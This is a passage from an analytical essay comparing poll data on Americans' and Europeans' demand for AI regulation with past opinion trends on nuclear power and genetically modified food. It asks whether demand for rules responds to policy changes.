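Between the first and second surveys, Biden signed his executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act entered into force. On the thermostatic view, net support should have fallen unless the level of regulation people wanted rose faster than the actual level. That is quite possible, because ChatGPT had been public for only about ten weeks when YouGov first asked, and by September 2024 Americans had had almost two years of news about what such systems could do. Few of them would have known what the Biden order required, so policy may have done little to offset their growing worry.

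The rise came mostly from a decline in the groups that thought the rules were adequate or excessive. The share wanting no change halved, from 16% to 8%, as did the share wanting less regulation, from 10% to 5%. The "not sure" group shrank only from 16% to 14%, so undecided people making up their minds account for little of the rise.

Over the same period, the share of Democrats who wanted AI to be *much* more regulated rose from 32% to 61%, while the share of Republicans rose only from 35% to 37%. That difference is far too large to be chance, even with only 250 to 380 people in each party's sample. It fits the thermostatic model poorly, because that model predicts that both parties would want less additional regulation once a president had introduced some. Party cues explain it better, since a Democratic president was telling his supporters that AI needed rules. But Democrats tend to want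 more regulation of most industries, and they may have come to see AI as another industry like oil or banking. By August 2025 the shares were 55% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans, though each figure is based on about 150 people.

Britain offers a rough comparison because it passed no general AI law in these years. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies, have twice asked people there what would make them more comfortable with AI. The share choosing laws and regulation rose from 62% in 2022–23 to 72% in late 2024. This question comes closer to measuring how much regulation people want in total, rather than whether they want more than they have now, because someone satisfied with current law could still say that laws make them more comfortable. The 10-point rise therefore suggests that the total amount of regulation people want increased. If it increased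 by a similar amount in America, that could account for much of the American rise.

If Biden's order had satisfied some of the American demand for regulation, we would expect that demand to have risen less in the United States than in Britain. The share of Americans wanting more regulation rose by 14 points, which shows no sign of such an effect. But the American and British survey questions differ too much for the comparison to rule it out.

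### AI compared with 39 other industries

The later rise seems to fit the thermostatic model better. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, his party tried to block state AI laws, and by March 2026 more Americans wanted AI regulated. But if Americans were reacting to AI policy in particular, demand for regulating AI should have risen faster than demand for regulating other things, such as tobacco.

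Demand for AI rules has not followed policy since 2023. A natural comparison is with eight of the nine industries that ranked just behind AI in September 2024 by the share of people wanting much more regulation: firearms, pharmaceuticals, pornography, tobacco, health insurance, social media, health care, and oil and gas. By March 2026, net support for regulating these industries had risen by about 9.5 points on average, compared with 7 for AI.

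The choice of industries affects the result. The ninth, news media, had dropped 8 points by August 2025. A fairer test uses the 39 industries other than AI that YouGov included in all four surveys.

| Period | Direction of AI policy | Change for AI | Average change for 39 other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to September 2024 | Tighter | +19 | +2.7 |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | Federal policy looser | −3 | +5.1 |
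| August 2025 to March 2026 | Federal policy looser, some states tighter | +10 | +1.7 |
| *September 2024 to March 2026* | *Federal policy looser, some states tighter* | *+7* | *+6.8* |

The first rise in demand for regulation was almost entirely confined to AI. YouGov (2024) reported that views on regulating other industries had changed little. AI overtook pharmaceuticals as the industry Americans were most likely to want regulated more.

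In the second rise, over the eighteen months from September 2024, net support for regulating AI grew by almost exactly as much as net support for regulating everything else. AI policy may still have had some influence, because the margin of error on the AI figure leaves room for an extra effect of several points in either direction. But the rise from 72% to 79% is not good evidence that Americans noticed looser AI rules and objected to them.

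The timing also differs. Most of the increase for other industries came in the first year, while AI stayed flat. AI's increase came after August 2025, when California and New York enacted AI laws and Trump signed his order against state laws. If federal loosening caused that increase, the delay in people's reaction would need explaining. However, the August 2025 figure for AI is the least precise of the four, and sampling error in it could have produced the whole pattern.

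### A general reaction to deregulation

Between September 2024 and August 2025, net support for regulation rose in 32 of the 39 other industries, so perhaps Americans were reacting to a government that was cutting rules in general. That would still be a thermostatic response, but to the overall direction of policy rather than to AI policy specifically. Soroka and Wlezien found the same on education and the environment, where Americans responded to total social spending more than to each programme's budget.

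Two of the declines hint that opinion was responding to policy. Net support for regulating higher education fell by 4 points and for regulating the news media by 8, while the Trump administration was intervening more in both fields by pressing universities and broadcasters to change their conduct. If public opinion works like a thermostat, support should fall in those fields and rise elsewhere. But each figure is based on about 500 people in the 2025 survey, and even the fall for news media is within its margin of error of about 10 points.

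A bigger weakness in the case for a general reaction is that part of the movement began under Biden. Across the 39 industries, the average share wanting *less* regulation fell from 17.6% in February 2023 to 14.7% in September 2024 and 11.8% in August 2025. It fell as much before Trump's election as after it. The share wanting *more* slipped from 43.2% to 42.9%, then rose to 45.1%. A reaction to Trump might explain that rise of about 2 points, but something else had already been reducing opposition to regulation for at least a year and a half.

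People also have to notice deregulation before they can react to it. In September 2024, 52% of Americans told YouGov that Trump wanted to decrease government regulation. By August 2025, after months of deregulation, only 45% said so, and 28% thought he wanted to increase it. In March 2026, 48% said he wanted to decrease it. Many respondents may have been thinking of tariffs or immigration enforcement, which are also forms of government intervention. YouGov could use its existing data to check whether demand for regulation rose mainly among people who thought Trump was cutting it.

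### The ceiling on AI's figure

AI moved the most relative to the room it had left to rise. Net support cannot exceed +100, and AI was already at +67 in September 2024, so its 7-point rise closed 21% of the remaining gap. The average industry started at +28, and its 6.8-point rise closed less than 10%. The eight highly ranked industries started at +40 and closed 16%.

Neither measure is obviously right. Counting points assumes that the last few holdouts are as easy to persuade as the first waverers, which is probably wrong. Counting the proportion of the gap assumes that everyone could eventually be won over, but some people will always dislike regulation or decline to answer. Comparing AI with the pharmaceutical industry avoids both assumptions, because the two started almost level in February 2023, with pharmaceuticals at +51 and AI at +48. Pharmaceuticals rose to +56 in September 2024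 and +63 in August 2025. So an industry near the top of the list could still gain 7 points in the first year of loosening, when AI gained nothing.

If AI rules loosened further, a ceiling could also keep YouGov's question from picking up much of any new demand, because most people who might ask for more regulation already do. The share wanting *much* more regulation would have more room to rise. It went from 33% in February 2023 to 49%, 50% and then 59%.

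Even with a perfect measure, comparing AI with the other 39 industries could show whether opinion on AI moved differently, but not why opinion moved on all of them. The other industries are not a control group unaffected by policy, because Washington was also loosening rules on oil, banking and much else. If the public reacted separately to each industry's rules, support for regulation could have risen equally across all of them. Views on AI may also have affected answers about related industries. Net support for regulating "technology" rose from +33 in February 2023 to +43 and then +53, and some respondents were presumably thinking of chatbots.

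### Other questions that pollsters have repeated

Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. The share who thought it was doing enough fell from 15% to 13%. Two samples of a thousand would be barely large enough to distinguish a five-point change from chance, but YouGov found a change in the same direction.

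Quinnipiac also asked about the harm people expected from AI, and those answers moved further.

| Quinnipiac question | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | +5 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% | +10 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% | +14 |

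Growing pessimism about AI could explain much of the rise in demand for rules, even if the public did not react to policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and bad. If 11% of the public moved from the second group to the first and adopted its views, the share answering "too little" would rise by almost 3 points, more than half of Quinnipiac's increase. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys that asked different questions and assumes that pessimism causes the demand for rules.

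Americans also used AI more as they grew gloomier about it. The share who told Quinnipiac they had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. So far, this wider use has not calmed the public as a whole or reduced its demand for rules. Among individuals, AI use and demand for rules are only weakly related. In the University of Southern California's October 2026 survey, 73% of daily users said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 76% of people who never used it, according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026).

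In Navigator Research's polling, the share wanting more AI regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026, when 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they loved AI, 57% wanted more regulation in the October poll. In those ten months the federal government adopted its voluntary system for early access to new models, and Illinois passed the strictest state AI law so far. The thermostatic model, in which demand for rules falls as policy tightens, would by itself predict some easing, at least among people who had heard of these measures. Demand instead rose slightly, during a summer and autumn with many disclosures about AI misbehaviour.

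Pew Research Center's repeated question can't extend this record because it measures confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rather than demand for rules. In February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no such confidence, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

None of the American questions that pollsters have repeated since 2023 shows a swing back. This is weak evidence against the thermostatic view, because there has been no large, well-publicised tightening of the rules for people to react to. The federal government has imposed few binding duties on AI companies in that time, and the strongest state duties have not yet taken effect.

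### Europe and the seven-country experiment

The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a tightening. The best test would be a poll that asked the same relative question in the same European countries before August 2024 and again after the Act's first bans and duties took effect in 2025. If Europeans responded to policy, their demand for more regulation should have grown more slowly than demand in Britain, which had no such law. Without such a series, the next best test is to compare countries at a single moment.

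For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked people to rate their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in India and South Africa, where responses were still well on the side of agreement.

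Germans already lived under the AI Act, and they were less emphatic than the British or the Americans, who had no general AI law. This doesn't show that the Act satisfied Germans' demand for rules, because respondents were asked for their absolute preference, and a German who is content with the Act has no reason to agree less firmly. Nor was support consistently weaker where rules were stricter, since China's government controls AI tightly and its public was among the most supportive. These rankings may reflect national habits in using a seven-point scale as much as differences in law.

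Lundgren and Tallberg's main contribution concerns what people want regulation to do. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, so that they could estimate how much each feature mattered. The proposals covered AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would draw it up, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

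Purpose affected people's choices most. They chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the gap on either of the other features. That gap understates the preference for safety, because respondents could not choose between safety and innovation when both proposals in a pair had the same purpose, which happened about 43% of the time. The gap implies that about 61% chose safety when the purposes differed. By the same calculation, only about 53% chose the proposal from governments over the one from firms.

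The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In the United States it conflicts with federal policy, which Lundgren and Tallberg describe as putting innovation first. This is some reason to think that American demand would respond to a new law's content, not only its existence. A federal statute that people saw as a favour to the industry might leave demand unchanged, even if its sponsors called it regulation. Who writes the rules may matter less, at least in the seven countries taken together, though Americans did prefer government to firms.

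American surveys show the same pattern. In an AP-NORC poll from late September, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of both parties agreed. But 39% trusted neither party to do a better job on AI, so people may be slow to believe that any new law has given them what they asked for.

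Support for regulation in the seven countries rose with perceived risk and knowledge of AI, but did not depend on political ideology or trust in government. Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences to change as people experience the technology's effects. If they are right, the amount of regulation people want will keep changing for reasons that have little to do with legislation. They ran their survey only once, so it cannot test that prediction.

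### How wording changes the level

American surveys in 2026 produced very different levels of demand, even when they offered people a choice between more regulation and less.

| Survey in 2026 | More, or "too little" now | Less, or "too much" now | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, list of industries, March | 79% | 5% | +74 |
| YouGov, AI alone, March–April | 75% | 4% | +71 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 65% | 8% | +57 |
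| Navigator Research, October | 66% | 12% | +54 |
| The Center Square, June | 45% | 13% | +32 |

The highest and lowest net figures are 42 points apart, more than twice the largest change in the YouGov series. If someone lined these surveys up by date, differences between pollsters alone would make demand appear to collapse in the spring and recover by the autumn.

The Center Square (2026), a news service, reported that 45% of registered voters thought there was too little government regulation of AI. Another 23% thought it was about right, and 18% were not sure. Annenberg asked a similar question, but almost everyone who answered chose one of the three substantive answers. Leaving out the unsure raises The Center Square's 45% to 56%, which closes about half of the gap with Annenberg's 65%.

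Party does not explain the rest. In The Center Square's poll, 53% of Democrats answered "too little", the same share as Republicans in Annenberg's. The phrase "government regulation" may put some people off, while Annenberg asked about what the government had done, which invites criticism of officials. Other polls point to a similar effect, in that people seem to dislike regulation in the abstract but want it for almost any industry a pollster names. In answer to Gallup's long-running question, more Americans have said there is too much government regulation of business in general than too little. Yet in September 2024 YouGov found that, for each of the 40 industries it asked about, more people wanted more regulation than wanted less.

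Polls with nearly identical questions can still get different results. The University of Southern California found 76% saying "too little" in October, 11 points more than Annenberg found in February and March. Some of that gap may be a real increase, since Navigator's figure also rose during the year. But the university also asked about data centres, which are unpopular, and used a different panel. It is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from a change in opinion and how much from the difference in method.

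Even one firm can get different answers within weeks. In March 2026, 59% of the people who saw AI in YouGov's list of industries wanted it *much* more regulated. When YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked about AI by itself around the start of April, 48% did. The 11-point gap is well beyond the margin of error of about 6 points. The list may have encouraged people to compare AI with fashion and restaurants, next to which it looks dangerous. In the other survey, people had just answered questions about their feelings towards AI and its effects on society, and many had said they were curious or hopeful as well as worried.

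Support for at least somewhat more regulation was similar in the two versions, at 79% and 75%. Wording affected how strongly people expressed themselves more than which side they took. Tracking the share who want *much* more regulation therefore leaves more room for change below the ceiling, but that share is also more sensitive to how pollsters ask the question.

Other poll questions produce high figures but don't measure relative preference. In May, Fox News found that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In a Harris poll reported in October, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Support for such an agency is an absolute preference, so it might stay at 74% even if Congress created it and demand for further rules fell.

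Two polls for The Center Square, both carried out by Noble Predictive Insights, show no swing back against AI regulation, although their main figures differ by 19 points. In April 2025, 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026). In June 2026, 45% said there was too little regulation. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the questions differed. A voter who was happy with the current rules could say yes to the first question but would have answered "about the right amount" to the second. Adding the 23% who gave that answer to the 45% who said "too little" makes 68%, slightly more than the 64% in 2025.

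## Nuclear power: opinion after accidents, phase-outs and revivals

Polling on nuclear power goes back much further than polling on AI. American pollsters have asked about nuclear power since 1945, through three major reactor accidents, a steep tightening of safety rules and a recent drive to build reactors again.

However, these polls mostly ask whether people favour nuclear energy or want more reactors, and seldom whether the rules are strict enough. Someone may want more reactors and also want a resident inspector at each one. Approval of nuclear energy may even rise because the rules have become stricter, so it cannot be used to measure demand for regulation.

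### Approval depends on the question

In the 1970s and 1980s, pollsters usually asked whether the country should build more nuclear plants. In 1994 Gallup began asking whether people favoured using nuclear energy as one way to provide electricity, which a person can support without wanting more plants. Pew Research Center asked first about the government promoting nuclear power and later about building more plants. The National Science Foundation charts responses to the Gallup and Pew questions from 1994 to 2017 as four separate lines.

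Joining polls that asked different questions about nuclear power into one trend would create false swings, as it would with AI polls. In March 1999, an Associated Press poll found that 45% of Americans supported using nuclear power to generate electricity and 31% opposed it, a net approval of +14 (Bolsen and Cook, *Public Opinion on Energy Policy, 1974-2006*). Another national poll that month asked about building more plants and found 26% in favour and 60% against, a net approval of −34 (Rosa, *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*).

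Bisconti Research (2026), which has polled for the nuclear industry, finds about three-quarters of Americans in favour of using nuclear power. Gallup's most recent figure on an almost identical question, from March 2025, is 61%.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The polling firms Harris and Cambridge Reports had been asking people about new plants for years, so the accident's effect on opinion is unusually clear. *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981) combined the two series.

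| Building more nuclear plants | Before the accident | Spring 1979 | Summer 1979 to mid-1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | 54% | 42% | 47% |
| Oppose | 28% | 44% | 42% |

Opposition rose about twice as much as support fell, because many undecided people began to oppose new plants. The undecided share dropped from about 18% to 12%. Support partly recovered within months and then stopped recovering. Rankin and colleagues found no trend in any series, either before or after the accident. Opinion had shifted to a new level and stayed there for at least two years.

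The monthly figures fluctuated more. In the Harris polls, supporters of new plants led by 26 points before the accident, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. Their lead shrank to 1 point, then recovered to 19 by August. In late October the Kemeny Commission, a presidential inquiry into the accident, published its report, and opponents briefly took the lead. By January 1980 supporters were ahead by 12. An official inquiry is often the first step towards tighter rules, but it also puts the accident back in the news. A poll taken then can't separate reactions to possible new rules from renewed alarm about the accident.

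The accident did not cause all of the decline. In a series of surveys asking about a nuclear plant in the respondent's own area, support fell from 57% in 1971 to 28% in 1980, and much of that fall came before the accident. In October 1978, Harris found that people already opposed a plant in their community by 56% to 35%. CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question shortly after the accident and found almost no change.

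Earlier research that Rankin and colleagues cite found that people who already lived near a nuclear plant supported nuclear power more than the general public did. These residents may have grown used to the plant, as policy feedback would predict, but some worked there, and people who feared reactors could choose to live elsewhere.

The national average also combines different trends among men and women. Men's support had nearly returned to its old level by 1981, while women's had fallen further and had not recovered. The gap remained in March 2026, when Gallup (2026) found that 61% of men and 31% of women wanted the United States to put more emphasis on nuclear power.

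### Chernobyl and a long spell of opposition

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 turned a divided American public against nuclear power. Afterwards, 62% opposed building more nuclear plants, the first time a majority had done so, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, a review of polls by the Roper Center. Opposition had changed little by 1999, when it stood at 60%, according to Rosa.

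People who opposed building more nuclear plants were split on whether to close existing ones. In an April 1986 poll for *USA Today*, 47% of these opponents wanted existing plants to keep running, and 45% wanted them shut down. That November, 52% of Americans called nuclear power a realistic choice, though not a good one.

Tighter rules did not prevent any of this. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how the 1979 accident led officials and companies to develop much stricter safety standards. Rankin and colleagues had expected strict regulation to restore public support slowly, provided there were no more accidents. The Chernobyl accident ended that test after seven years, even though it happened in another country under different rules.

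Approval of building more nuclear plants to generate electricity later recovered somewhat, rising from 41% in 1991 to 51% in 2001 in polls by CBS News and the *New York Times*. That could be the slow return of trust that Rankin and colleagues predicted. But the second poll was taken in June 2001, when crude oil prices had been rising and California was having rolling blackouts, so people also had a new reason to want more electricity.

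The thermostatic equation does little to explain this period. No company had ordered a reactor in the United States since 1978. If people had turned against building reactors because they had enough, their opposition should have eased as construction dwindled. The amount of nuclear power they wanted must therefore have fallen, and accidents are the most obvious reason.

### Why Fukushima had less effect

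In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Gallup had polled Americans a few days earlier and found 57% in favour of nuclear energy, and it found the same share a year later. Soon after the accident, seven in ten Americans said it had made them more concerned about a nuclear disaster in the United States. But two weeks after the tsunami, Gallup found that a clear majority still thought American plants were safe, almost the same share as in 2009.

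Support for building new plants was more fragile. Among likely voters, it fell from 49% in February 2010 to 40% within days of the accident, while opposition rose from 27% to 38%, according to Rasmussen Reports' *40% Still Support New Nuclear Plants In U.S., 38% Oppose* (2011). This cut the lead for building from 22 points to 2, and by May 2012 it had recovered only to 6, according to Rasmussen Reports' *44% Support Building More U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2012). An analyst would conclude from the Rasmussen series alone that most of the damage lasted more than a year, but from the Gallup series alone that Fukushima had no lasting effect.

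The accidents had very different effects on American opinion. Three Mile Island injured nobody, as far as anyone knew at the time, but it happened in the United States and almost every American heard of it. Fukushima was a far worse accident, but it happened far away. Distance can't fully explain the difference, because Chernobyl was also far away. By 2011, most Americans had lived with reactors for decades without another accident at home as serious as Three Mile Island, and many may have made up their minds about nuclear power.

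### Energy prices and the revival

Gallup's question about the use of nuclear energy gives the best continuous record since the 1990s. The table combines readings from *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and earlier Gallup reports.

| Year | Favour using nuclear energy | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% | Gallup first asks the question |
| 2001 | 46% | Opinion evenly divided |
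| 2010 | 62% | Oil prices up; federal loan guarantees for two reactors |
| 2011 | 57% | A few days before Fukushima |
| 2012 | 57% | One year after Fukushima |
| 2015 | 51% | Cheaper oil |
| 2016 | 44% | A glut of oil |
| 2019 | 49% | Opinion evenly divided |
| 2022 | 51% | Petrol prices soaring |
| 2023 | 55% | Inflation still a concern |
| 2025 | 61% | Technology companies seek power for AI data centres |

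American support for nuclear power in Gallup's series was lowest five years after Fukushima, which is late for a reaction to an accident. Gallup attributes the low to cheap energy and says that Americans have generally favoured nuclear power more when oil was expensive. Concern about energy probably also limited the loss of support after Three Mile Island. In 1979 Americans ranked the energy crisis second only to inflation among national problems. Rankin and colleagues found that views on local plants depended almost as much on whether people thought nuclear power would free the country from Arab oil as on whether they thought reactors were safe.

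Energy prices explain the latest rise less well. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about the cost and availability of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, yet support for nuclear energy rose by 10 points. Support grew by 12 points among Republicans and 8 among independents between 2023 and 2025, while it stood at only 46% among Democrats. Party cues may have contributed, but they can't fully explain the rise, because support for building more plants grew in both parties between 2020 and 2025, from 43% to about 59% overall, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*.

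Looser regulation did not start the revival in public support for nuclear power. Support was already rising when Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up reactor licensing. In late May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide applications faster, but Gallup and Pew had already finished their surveys for the year. More plausibly, politicians responded to a friendlier public, or both responded to the growing demand for electricity.

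Gallup asks whether the country should put more, less or the same emphasis on nuclear power as it does now, which resembles the relative questions that researchers use to test the thermostat. Net support for more emphasis was +5 in 2013, −3 in 2019, +11 in 2021 and +21 in March 2026. The increase since 2019 is far too large to be chance. Over the same years the federal government became more supportive of nuclear power, which by itself should have lowered demand for more emphasis. Perhaps the emphasis people wanted rose faster than the government's support, or perhaps people judge emphasis by the reactors they see being built, of which there have been very few. Either way, the question is about how much nuclear power to have, and someone who wants more of it could favour stricter or looser safety rules.

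### Demand for stricter safety rules

Rankin and colleagues compiled a few repeated poll questions that relate more closely to regulation. Gallup asked whether nuclear plants were safe enough under present rules or should cut back operations until stricter rules were in place. Harris asked whether all plants should close until the federal government knew more about the risks.

| Date | Gallup: safe enough | Gallup: cut back until rules are stricter | Harris: close until risks are better known |
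|---|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | 34% | 40% | Not asked |
| April 1979 | 24% | 66% | 40% |
| May 1979 | Not asked | Not asked | 43% |
| January 1980 | 30% | 55% | Not asked |
| December 1980 | Not asked | Not asked | 45% |

The table omits a Gallup reading for June 1979 because every figure matches June 1976 exactly, which is probably a misprint.

After the accident, demand for stricter rules rose 26 points on Gallup's question, then fell 11 points over the next nine months. The drop is large enough to be real, and it came as the government was starting to tighten oversight, so it fits the thermostatic view. It also fits fading alarm, the later stage of the issue-attention cycle. The share answering "cut back" minus the share answering "safe enough" went from +6 before the accident to +42 just after it and +25 in January 1980, so a little under half of the surge had gone. Over the same nine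 months, supporters of new plants regained a similar proportion of their lost lead in the Harris polls. The two recoveries would have no particular reason to match so closely if demand for rules had eased mainly because people noticed new ones.

The Harris figures moved the other way. Support for closing the plants until the risks were better understood rose from 40% to 45% in twenty months. That change is barely larger than sampling error, but the public was no less willing to support such a temporary closure after those months of official action.

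Neither question measures demand for regulation separately. Someone who wanted stricter rules but also wanted the plants to run at full power had no good answer to Gallup's question. Respondents who told Harris they disapproved of closing the plants might have wanted tougher inspections or no inspections at all.

Other polls suggest that many Americans who opposed nuclear power opposed it only under the existing rules. Resources compared twelve questions that paired new plants with a statement about safety. Opposition shifted by 40 points depending on how much assurance the question gave. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt on new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to new licences if the government required better standards.

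In 1980, voters in four states were again readier to attach conditions to future reactors than to give up existing ones. Maine rejected a measure that would have closed its only nuclear plant, and Missouri and South Dakota also turned down severe restrictions. Oregon, however, voted to halt new plants until a federal waste site was available and to require voters' approval for each one.

In March 2011 Rasmussen Reports used a better question, asking voters whether there was too much government regulation of the nuclear industry, not enough, or about the right level (*Questions*, 2011). If a pollster had asked this every year since 1976, the answers would show whether demand for regulation fell as the rules tightened after Three Mile Island. YouGov could start such a series now by adding nuclear power to its list of 45 industries. The list did not include nuclear power in March 2026, so YouGov's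 surveys also can't compare demand for nuclear rules with demand for AI rules.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany changed course more sharply than the United States. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the operating lives of the country's reactors. After Fukushima it shut down eight of the seventeen, and in June 2011 parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. Most Germans supported the phase-out at the time. By the summer of 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and cut gas deliveries to Europe, most wanted the last three reactors to keep running past the deadline. The government kept them open until April 2023, and in polls that month more people opposed the closure than supported it.

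This looks like a thermostatic response, since Germans wanted more nuclear power as their government got rid of it. But the energy crisis came in the same year as the phase-out deadline, and it could have changed opinion on its own. Polls from 2011 to 2021 would help distinguish the two explanations, because reactors were closing while gas was mostly cheap. A steady rise in support for nuclear power over that decade would favour the thermostatic explanation, while a sudden jump in 2022 would favour the energy crisis.

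The choice had also changed. In 2011 Germans were considering a phase-out that would take a decade, which left time to build replacements. By 2022 the question was whether to switch off three working power stations during a fuel shortage. A person could reasonably have supported the phase-out in 2011 and opposed the shutdown in 2022.

The German reversal is also a poor precedent for ordinary regulation, because a phase-out is a ban. Germans who wanted the reactors kept open were not asking for fewer safety inspections. The closest parallel in AI would be a government banning a widely used product and the public then wanting it back. People might still want audits of AI developers as much as before.

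### Differences between reactors and AI

No AI failure has yet had the public impact of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 reached the public as a series of smaller stories, so pollsters can't compare opinion before and after a single date. Three Mile Island suggests that an AI accident could have a lasting effect without killing anyone, if it happened close to home and dominated the news.

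However, an AI accident would come when fewer people are undecided. In June 1976, 26% of Americans had no opinion on Gallup's question about nuclear safety rules, and most of the later surge could have come from people like them. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, only 8% were unsure about AI regulation, and 79% already wanted more. A serious accident could hardly add 26 points to that share. Its effect would be easier to see in support for a pause or a ban.

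People also know AI firsthand, unlike nuclear reactors. Electricity from a nuclear plant is the same as electricity from coal, so most Americans could judge nuclear power only by what they heard about it. By contrast, ChatGPT grew from over 500 million weekly users in March 2025 to 810 million in November, according to YouGov's *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI, Big Tech*. Being used to AI could soften people's reaction to an accident, as familiarity may have done for those who lived near nuclear plants. It would also make them quicker to notice a rule that took away something they used.

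Reactors changed slowly enough for regulators to catch up. A plant took more than ten years to plan and build, and there were no new orders after 1978, so the rules written after Three Mile Island applied to much the same reactors for decades. AI changes much faster, so new models could lead people to want more regulation before anyone has seen the previous law work.

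## Genetically modified food: opinion after moratoriums and labels

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or micro-organisms whose genes scientists have altered, for example to help a crop resist disease. It reached European shops in the mid-1990s, and the EU has regulated it tightly for most of the time since. No GM food accident has had anything like the impact of Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, so the effect of strict rules on opinion should be easier to isolate than it is for nuclear power. Surveys on GM food, like those on nuclear power, are limited because they mostly measure approval of the technology and seldom measure demand for rules.

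### What Europeans thought while the rules tightened

In 1998 the EU stopped approving new GM products. The Scientist's *Consumer fear cancels European GM research* calls this a de facto moratorium and says it followed public pressure. In 2003 the EU adopted rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients through the supply chain, and in 2004 it began approving products again. But little changed on farms. By 2010 the EU allowed farmers to grow only two GM crops, and six countries had bans of their own.

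The European Commission surveyed opinion on biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010. George Gaskell and colleagues analysed the last wave in the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), which also gives earlier results by country. One repeated question asked whether biotechnology or genetic engineering would improve our way of life, have no effect or make things worse. The report turns the answers into an index:

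index = 100 × (optimists − pessimists) / (optimists + pessimists + "no effect")

People were also asked whether they agreed that GM food should be encouraged. The table shows both measures averaged across the twelve countries that belonged to the European Community in 1991. The averages are unweighted, so Luxembourg counts as much as Germany, and they leave out people with no opinion.

| Survey | Optimism about biotechnology | Support for GM food | EU rules at the time |
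|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | +54 | No figure | GM food not yet in shops |
| 1993 | +46 | No figure | GM food not yet in shops |
| 1996 | +38 | 52% | First products on sale |
| 1999 | +22 | 40% | Approvals halted |
| 2002 | +35 | 42% | Approvals still halted |
| 2005 | +52 | 33% | Labels required, approvals resumed |
| 2010 | +43 | 28% | Two crops approved, six national bans |

Support for GM food almost halved in fourteen years of mostly strict regulation, so the rules did not win people over. It is harder to say whether they reduced support. The biggest drop came between 1996 and 1999, and the halt on approvals was partly a response to it. BSE ("mad cow disease") and other scandals had also damaged Europeans' confidence in regulators generally during those years.

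Support rose by about 2 points during the halt, then fell by 9 points between 2002 and 2005, when labels came in and approvals resumed. Labels might have alarmed people, or people might have objected to the EU letting new GM products in again. But EU law can't explain much of the difference between countries, because the same rules applied in all of them. Support fell from 52% to 27% in the Netherlands, stayed at 56% in Portugal, and rose from 35% to 42% in Italy.

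### Medicine and food

Between 1999 and 2005, Europeans became much more optimistic about biotechnology and less willing to support GM food. Anyone who had tracked only the general question would have reported that opposition was melting away. (The dip in optimism in 2010 may owe something to wording. Earlier surveys asked half the sample about "biotechnology" and half about "genetic engineering", and the 2010 survey put the two terms together.)

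Much of the optimism probably comes from medicine. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* found that, in an earlier survey wave, people opposed GM food but had very positive views of genetic testing and of medicines made with biotechnology. In 2010, 64% of Europeans approved of gene therapy and 63% of research on embryonic stem cells. Support for GM food also varied with the source of the gene. Apples with a resistance gene from a bacterium or an animal had 33% support, compared with 55% if the gene came from a wild apple.

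Much of this approval depended on regulation. When the 2010 survey described synthetic biology, which most people had never heard of, 36% approved as long as strict laws governed it, and only 3% approved without special laws.

### Trust in regulators rose while support fell

If strict rules calm people, they should do so by increasing trust in regulation. Gaskell, Stares and colleagues (2006), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, report that Europeans grew more confident in the EU's regulation of biotechnology, but find no evidence that this changed what people intended to buy. Between 2005 and 2010, trust in national governments as regulators and in EU lawmaking rose again, while support for GM food continued to fall.

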